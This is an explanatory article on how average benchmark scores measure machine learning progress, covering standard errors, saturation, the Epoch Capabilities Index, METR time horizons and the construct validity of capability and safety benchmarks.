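# Average benchmark scores as measures of progress and safety in machine learning

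## What a benchmark score is and how it became the measure of progress

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Because there are no written rules to read, researchers find out how good a program is by testing it. The usual test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items and a rule for scoring the answers. The items may be photographs to label, recordings to transcribe or exam questions. The rule gives each answer a mark, and a system's score is its average mark over all the items. Researchers use these scores to compare systems.

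*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what conclusions benchmark scores can support, lists four components of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into two parts, a metric, and a public ranking, or "leaderboard". MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, has all four. The problem is to tell which digit a small grey image shows. The dataset has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images a system labels correctly. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept the ranking on his personal website. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reproduces the ranking from February 1999, when a simple linear classifier got 12% of the test images wrong and the best entry got 0.7% wrong. Current methods get about 13 of the 10,000 test images wrong, an accuracy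 of 99.87%.

The split between training and test sets matters because a program can do well on examples it was trained on by storing them. Developers may use the training set however they like, but they hold back the test set so that results on it indicate how the system would do on new cases. In practice, developers consult the same test set repeatedly, which makes those results less reliable.

### The score as an estimate

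Let sᵢ be the mark on item i, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over n items the score is the sample mean:

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Researchers treat those n items as a sample from a much larger population of cases, the test distribution. They usually want to know the system's expected performance, the average mark it would get over that whole population. Nobody can observe this average directly, but if the sampling is right, the law of large numbers guarantees that the sample mean converges to it as n grows.

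The standard error measures how far off the sample mean is likely to be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language models, gives it as the square root of the variance of the marks divided by n. For marks of 0 and 1 this reduces to

SE = √( s̄ (1 − s̄) / n )

If a system scores 90% on 1,000 items, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 88.1% to 91.9%.

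Suppose a second system scores 91%. If the two systems answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.3 points, larger than the gap itself. Testing them on the same questions reduces the error, because systems tend to miss the same questions and a question-by-question comparison removes some of the variation due to which questions were chosen. If their scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.93 points, so the one-point lead may still be noise. More questions would settle the matter, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a true three-point difference 80% of the time.

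Miller also gives an invented comparison of two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", on three real benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, but trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a test of school arithmetic in many languages. Only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought wins on the other two benchmarks. HumanEval has only 164 problems, too few to make Dreadnought's lead significant. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are the same 250 problems in different languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others, so the questions provide less evidence than 2,500 independent ones would. Miller also measured real Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that the standard error was three times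 as large as it would be if the questions were treated as independent.

Language models also add some randomness, because they usually draw each answer from a range of likely ones. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, the scores from testing the same model twice can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

### What the average assumes

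Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for inferring expected performance from a score: the test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions are sometimes enough. The second condition is hard to apply to real benchmarks because often there was never a population to draw from. One example is ImageNet, for many years the main test of image recognition. Its creators gathered candidate pictures from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to check the labels. Of the 1,000 categories in the standard version, 118 are breeds of dog. An ImageNet score estimates performance on whatever population that procedure yields, so a user whose photographs come from elsewhere faces a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in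 the test and the cases in use.

Even a small shift in the population can affect scores substantially. Barocas and colleagues describe an experiment in which Recht and three co-workers built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress in the field. The standard error would not have reflected this drop, because it covers only random sampling variation within one population. The ranking of the models, however, hardly changed.

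Taking the mean also assumes that every item should have the same weight, 1/n, and that every mistake is equally serious. A system that gets 100 out of 1,000 medical questions wrong scores 90% whether it misspelled 100 drug names or recommended 100 fatal doses.

Average-case performance is the mean result over the test items or the population they are drawn from, while worst-case performance is the result on the input, group or run where the system does worst. Between the two lies the tail, the rare outcomes that are much worse than the typical one. If L is the loss on a randomly chosen case, the average is the expected value E[L], the worst case is the largest value L can take, and the tail probability is the chance that L exceeds some high threshold. Statisticians also have specialized measures of the tail.

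Two systems can have the same expected loss but very different test scores and worst cases. In a hypothetical example, system A loses 1 unit on one case in ten, while system B loses 1,000 units on one case in 10,000 and nothing on the rest. Both have an expected loss of 0.1 units per case, but B's worst case is a thousand times worse than A's. If the test marks answers only as right or wrong, A scores about 90% and B about 99.99%, so B looks much better despite its catastrophic failures. A test of 1,000 items also has about a 90% chance of containing none of the cases on which B fails.

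### How shared tests took over

Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles behind machine learning benchmarks in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and sent his data to other researchers by post. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts that buyers first used benchmarks in computing to choose between computers, which they compared on standard mock programs. Artificial intelligence research, meanwhile, relied largely on promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a substantial part of a visual system.

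By the mid-1980s the sponsors had lost patience. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, restored funding for speech recognition by tying it to strict testing. The testing was partly meant to protect the field against an older charge that it lived on "glamour" and "deceit". The lecture slides *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) quote this charge and describe the protection as shared data, an objective metric and a neutral body to apply it.

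The first of these tests took place in March 1987, and Pallett (1987), *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, records the rules. Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN received about half of a corpus of recorded sentences to build their systems. The organisers planned to test on 1,200 sentences but cut the number to 100, largely because processing took so long. When live speakers visited, the systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour. A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right, and laboratories could not exclude difficult sentences from the total. With 100 sentences, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and probably more here, since one set of 100 came from only ten speakers. The rules forbade tuning a system by repeated runs on the test sentences, but allowed exceptions so broad that Pallett conceded they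 amounted to training on the test material.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says the poor results of 1987 helped bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, put the slump earlier and credit Wayne's tests with ending it for speech and language research. Their order of events is more convincing because Barocas and colleagues also describe a funding winter already under way when the programme began in 1986, and because Church was working in the field at the time.

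In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers already split data into training and test sets, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that reusing the same split dataset as a common yardstick was new. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

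An average over a shared test set suited this way of working very well. Labelling ImageNet took some 49,000 online workers several years, but anyone could then score a new model against the labels with little effort. Sharing a test set also made results from different laboratories comparable. Separate test sets would not have done so, given how much scores moved even when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet with great care. An average is also easy to optimise, because a developer can change something, run the test again and keep the change if the score goes up. Church remembered that researchers who had objected to two tests a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour." Worst-case performance doesn't give developers such a steady signal, because it changes only when the single worst failure changes. A sample can also show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst item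 in the sample.

### From ImageNet to saturation

In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries in the ImageNet competition by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. ImageNet then guided the field for most of a decade. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that it worked because models that ranked higher on ImageNet also ranked higher on other image datasets, even though their accuracies differed from one dataset to the next.

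Language tests stayed useful for less time. The harder SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018, within about a year. MMLU followed in 2020, with 14,042 multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro in 2024, with over 12,000 questions and ten options for each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best systems at or above the human baseline on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU. For a while, MMLU-Pro separated models somewhat better. Two OpenAI models about 1 point apart on MMLU were 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. But by early 2026, several model generations ago, the top fifteen models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87.0% and 91.2%. Eight of them were within 0.4 points of one another, with a standard error of about 0.3 points on each score.

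Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard by the standard error of that gap. A smaller result means a more saturated benchmark. If the top models cluster at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation instead. It rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, and older benchmarks received these ratings somewhat more often than newer ones.

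That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. For a 10,000-item test at 90%, this raises the standard error from 0.3 points to 3. With the ordinary formula, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated stays much the same, but only 18% of them remain in the same category. So "nearly half" is a rough estimate. The finding that benchmarks with large test sets take longer to saturate is what one would expect from the formula for standard errors.

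When a benchmark is saturated, systems may have mastered the task, as with MNIST, or the test may just be unable to distinguish better systems from worse ones. Either way, researchers move on to a harder benchmark, where scores start lower and are on a different scale. The record of progress is therefore made up of short series, each covering a few years, and anyone who wants a single long curve has to combine them into an index.

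## Combining many scores into one measure of progress

Benchmarks fail to distinguish between models when scores are near zero, as well as when they are saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two language models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. Tracking progress over a long period therefore requires both easy and hard benchmarks.

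Averaging a model's average scores across benchmarks fails as a measure of progress because models from different years have rarely been run on the same tests, and 70% on the tests of 2020 may well be a weaker result than 40% on those of 2026. Even if every model had been run on every test, a plain mean would implicitly give more weight to tests with widely spread scores. Suppose that scores range from 20% to 80% on one test and from 88% to 92% on another. Each test counts for half of the mean, but the ranking will follow the first almost entirely, because the differences on the second are too small to change it.

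### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ability in this theory is latent: nobody observes it, and the analyst infers it from the pattern of scores. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI relates them through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

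expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a = 0.1 and D = 140, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73%, a model with 160 about 88%, and a model with 170 about 95%. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 15 percentage points to the score, and the second adds only 7. Anyone watching the scores alone would think progress was slowing down. But with this slope, every ten points of capability multiply the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by the same factor of e, or about 2.7.

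The slope depends on how widely a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and over about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but it also saturates sooner.

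Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong American school students. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath. These four scores give a rough idea of how much harder FrontierMath is than GSM8K, although no single model gets an informative score on both. The full calculation uses the scores of about two hundred models at once to find the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

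Scores close to 0% or 100% give imprecise estimates of capability. On the benchmark with a = 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, but a rise from 95% to 96% corresponds to 2.3. When a score is near 100%, a few mislabelled items can therefore shift the estimate a lot. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and publishes a 90% interval with each estimate.

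The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Only the product a(C − D) affects the expected score, so expected scores would stay the same if we added 10 to every C and D, or if we doubled every C and D and halved every slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

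On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without such reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. Epoch fitted its line to models released up to June 2026. Extending the line to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the very top of the expected range.

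Comparing 14 points with 6 assumes that a point means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. On any one benchmark it does, in the sense that each point multiplies the odds by the same factor. But few benchmarks give informative scores at both 126 and 174, so across the whole range the assumption depends on a chain of overlapping tests and on the logistic curve having the right shape. The trend lines are also based on few models, 10 without reasoning and 13 with it. The acceleration is probably real, since time horizons, which have a different basis, show one at about the same time, but the exact ratio is less certain.

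### Testing the method

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairings of model and benchmark. Using only a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty and slope, the formula reproduced the actual scores fairly well. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. However, the formula had been fitted to these same scores, and matching them is easier than predicting new ones.

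A harder test was to predict METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the combined capability measure to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both numbers, and then predicted the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85. Predicting from a single benchmark instead gave 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath gave 0.97, higher than the combined measure, but on only about ten models.

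They also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress early. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration, so an alarm is little more than a reason to look for other evidence. On the real data, the method found a break in spring 2024, after which capabilities grew 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. A forecast made from the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

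Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

### Measuring capability in human time

An index value has no intuitive unit. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

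Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR produced the version that it used until May 2026. It designed 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with an automatic check of the result. Engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

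ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, which gives a 50% horizon of 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

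That factor can be large. METR's figures for GPT-5, relayed on the forum LessWrong by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore made the horizon 5.5 times shorter. This implies a β of about 0.56. On the same curve, GPT-5's 90% horizon would be about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute. The 99% figure is an extrapolation far beyond what the data can support, but it indicates that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to dependable work. A 50% success rate also doesn't show whether a model completes half of the tasks every time or all of them half the time. Only repeated runs of the same task can settle that.

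*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best 50% horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and METR now estimates that horizons double every 3.6 months. If the ratio of GPT-5's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon also held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model's 80% horizon would be about 5 hours.

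The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is expected from the formula, because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data.

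Saturation also affects time horizons. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the resulting uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three doublings, or about a year of progress at the November rate. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

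Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of human time are equal gains. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of the relationship, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were barely harder for the models than tasks of a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's. They do not dispute the exponential growth, since the fit does not use release dates.

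Epoch's measure can include almost any benchmark that enough models have taken, because it infers difficulty from the models' scores, but its points are abstract. METR's measure has a unit that anyone understands, but it needs a human time for every task, so it covers a narrower field, mostly software with automatic checks. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to tasks that call for judgment.

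The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of that name, measures something closer to employment. AI agents receive real freelance projects that clients paid for, and the score is the share of projects where evaluators find the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. Every project counts equally, whatever its size, and the score involves no latent ability or fitted curve. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two models are only five points apart on Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects to a professional standard.

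### Whether one axis is enough

Every slope in Epoch's formula is positive, so a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. Real models don't always follow this pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The formula fits people even less well. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. To fit both results, a person's C would have to be both higher and lower than the same model's.

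A natural repair is to give each model several capabilities and let each benchmark weigh them differently:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + … + aₖCₖ − d)))

Here d sets the benchmark's difficulty. This formula can fit uneven profiles, but it has many more unknowns. When most models have scores on only a few benchmarks, quite different sets of axes can fit those scores about equally well, and the analyst must add assumptions to choose between them. The resulting axes may not correspond to abilities with names. Epoch takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering alongside the general one.

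The choice of benchmarks also affects how much each skill counts towards the combined score. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, their method would count it roughly twice, even though the questions were the same. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model that is good at those will get a higher "general" capability score than it would from a collection with more vision or office work. Standard item response theory avoids the double counting because it uses answers to individual questions, but for many benchmarks only the averages are public.

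*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) argues that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. It treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, so that Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, applies to any benchmark that combines rankings. The theorem shows that with three or more candidates, no reasonable rule can guarantee that the order of two candidates never depends on the others. For example, if model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models are then added that lose to both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. B now leads, although both models' answers are the same as before.

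Zhang and Hardt measured how strongly such irrelevant changes affected seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks disagreed about which models were better, the less stable the overall ranking was. If all tasks rank the models alike, the combined ranking is perfectly stable, but then one task would be enough. Disagreement is the reason to use several tasks, but it also makes the result depend on how they are combined. Epoch's index doesn't average ranks, so the reversal above cannot occur in that form. But adding a model still changes the estimated difficulties and slopes, and therefore the estimated capabilities of all the other models.

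A single axis can be defended because it still predicts a great deal. Besides the results on time horizons, Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who looked for the independent directions along which benchmark scores vary most. Two directions explained most of the variation, and the first was close to general capability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

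This is good evidence that the index captures something broad, but the strength of the evidence depends on the range of models. Ho and colleagues' data run from Claude 2 and earlier models to GPT-5, and nearly every ability improved together over that range. Any two measures that both rise with release date will correlate, even if they would rank two models released in the same month differently. The index works best for comparing models released years apart, because their differences are large compared with the errors, and is much weaker for comparing contemporaries. In Epoch's data of September 2026, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162.5, with intervals about six points wide. Someone choosing between those four for a particular job would learn more from a benchmark that resembles the job.

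## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

Many benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reasoning or common sense, and people tend to read the score as the amount of that ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as intelligence directly, so they have to argue that a set of puzzles measures it.

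A precise score can still lack construct validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles, and told them to answer in a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 puzzles require a two-step route, such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. More puzzles like these would shrink the standard error, but the score would still depend on a formatting rule unrelated to reading.

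External validity is the separate question of whether results carry over to other data. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues) distinguishes a task, such as image classification, from a "learning problem", which is one dataset and one metric used to represent the task. External validity fails when progress on one learning problem doesn't bring progress on others for the same task. Results that carry over are evidence in a benchmark's favour, but they don't establish what it measures, because a shared flaw can make two benchmarks agree.

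### From a score to an ability

Suppose that a model scores 90% on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, and someone concludes that it reasons well. Freiesleben and Zezulka write inferences of this kind as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measured score, I is the conclusion, and A stands for the assumptions that have to hold as well. The stronger the conclusion, the more A has to contain.

The weakest conclusion is that the model would get about 90% of further problems right if the same people wrote them in the same way. This requires only the statistical conditions from the first section. The conclusion that the model would do as well on school arithmetic from other sources requires external validity. GSM8K's external validity is doubtful, since models have done markedly worse on a newer set of similar problems, probably because the original problems were in their training data.

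An arithmetic test needs content validity to support conclusions about reasoning, which means that its items must cover the important parts of reasoning and its scoring rule must reward it. GSM8K has no legal arguments or logic puzzles without numbers. Its creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the question.

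A scoring rule can also keep a benchmark from measuring the ability it names. The ImageNet competition accepted an answer if the correct label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would earn full marks. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get nothing, even if the photograph showed the dog sitting in a street. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label.

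When the evidence for an assumption is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the conclusion until the remaining evidence supports it. For GSM8K, the narrower conclusion is probably that a model does school arithmetic well. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "construct validity" for the whole set of assumptions, including the statistical ones, while Desai and colleagues use it more narrowly for the link between test and concept.

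### The argument against "general" benchmarks

Some benchmarks are presented as measuring much more than arithmetic. ImageNet came to represent progress in computer vision, and GLUE came to represent general language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Deborah Raji and four co-authors, argues that no benchmark can represent anything so general. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything. Its rooms follow no system, one contains only carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

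A dataset is finite, and somebody chose its contents, often from whatever was available. If the task is narrow, others can check that choice. For example, a test of reading handwritten postcodes should contain all ten digits in many people's handwriting, and anyone can see whether it does. "General" ability has no boundary, so nobody can identify what a dataset is missing or show that it is representative. Raji and colleagues also separate validity from reliability, since a test may rank models the same way every time and still not measure general understanding. They propose keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader behaviour through methods such as audits, adversarial testing and close analysis of errors.

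This is a strong argument against the name "general", but a weaker one against pooling many tests, because researchers can check whether a pooled score predicts performance elsewhere, and the indices in the previous section predicted it fairly well.

### What benchmark papers report about validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark creators defend the names they choose. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded what each paper said it was measuring, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what it concluded.

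Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability or behaviour they were testing. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Data that happened to be at hand supplied all the test items in 12.3% of the papers and some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test when comparing models.

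Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous, since the reviewers also counted papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

These percentages are approximate. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

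Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Creators should define what they are measuring, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the task. If they reuse old data, they should explain its limits. For example, AIME, a competition for school students, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles awkward ones. Creators should also check for contamination, use proper statistics, analyse the errors that models make, and argue explicitly that the test is a valid measure of the concept. GSM8K meets these standards fairly well. Its creators wrote new problems and reported variation between runs, but they did no error analysis and did not make clear how solving math problems demonstrates reasoning.

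### Whether tests with the same name agree

Desai and colleagues looked for evidence of validity in benchmark scores, although a benchmark's creators can also argue for its validity without running any tests. Psychologists check for convergent validity, which means that tests of the same concept agree with one another, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different concepts agree less. For example, two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should differ more from those of a bias test.

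Psychologists normally compare a new test with an established one, but almost no AI benchmark has been validated, so there is no trusted reference. Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks. They collected 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and gave each a broad label based on what its creators said it measured. They used four capability labels, including reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, including bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that were saturated and another four, including bAbI, where formatting problems had distorted the rankings, which left 48.

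For each pair of benchmarks they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's ranks on the two benchmarks, and none of the n models tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two benchmarks rank models identically and −1 when they rank them in opposite order. If two benchmarks rank four models identically except that the top two swap places, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8.

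Scores on capability tests with the same label correlated well, but the average correlation within a label was 0.29 lower for safety tests. Many pairs of refusal tests, of bias tests and of tests for detecting unsafe content had correlations near zero or below it. A model that looks unbiased on one bias test may therefore look biased on another.

The capability tests failed the other check. With summarisation excluded, two tests with different labels agreed as closely, on average, as two with the same label (a difference of 0.00). Whether a benchmark is labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge" is therefore almost no help in predicting how it will rank these models.

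Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison using answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They used a simpler version of the logistic formula in the previous section, in which each question has its own difficulty, all questions have the same slope, and each model has a hidden trait, θ.

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, first with one θ per model shared across both benchmarks and then with a separate θ for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them, using the AUC, which is the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a second θ should barely improve the AUC.

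The second θ raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for tests that share a capability label and 0.032 for tests that share a safety label. The gain was smaller between a reasoning test and a knowledge test (0.011) than between two reasoning tests (0.016).

The largest gain, 0.062, was between refusal tests, which reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal tests, which reward it for answering harmless ones. Their rankings had an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues treat this as a case of two distinct concepts. However, a single readiness to refuse, scored in opposite directions, could produce the same result, because the formula with one θ cannot represent an inverse relationship.

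### Method effects and the case of BBQ

Scores may also agree because of how a test is designed. Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark's design affected the scores far more than whether they were for gender or race.

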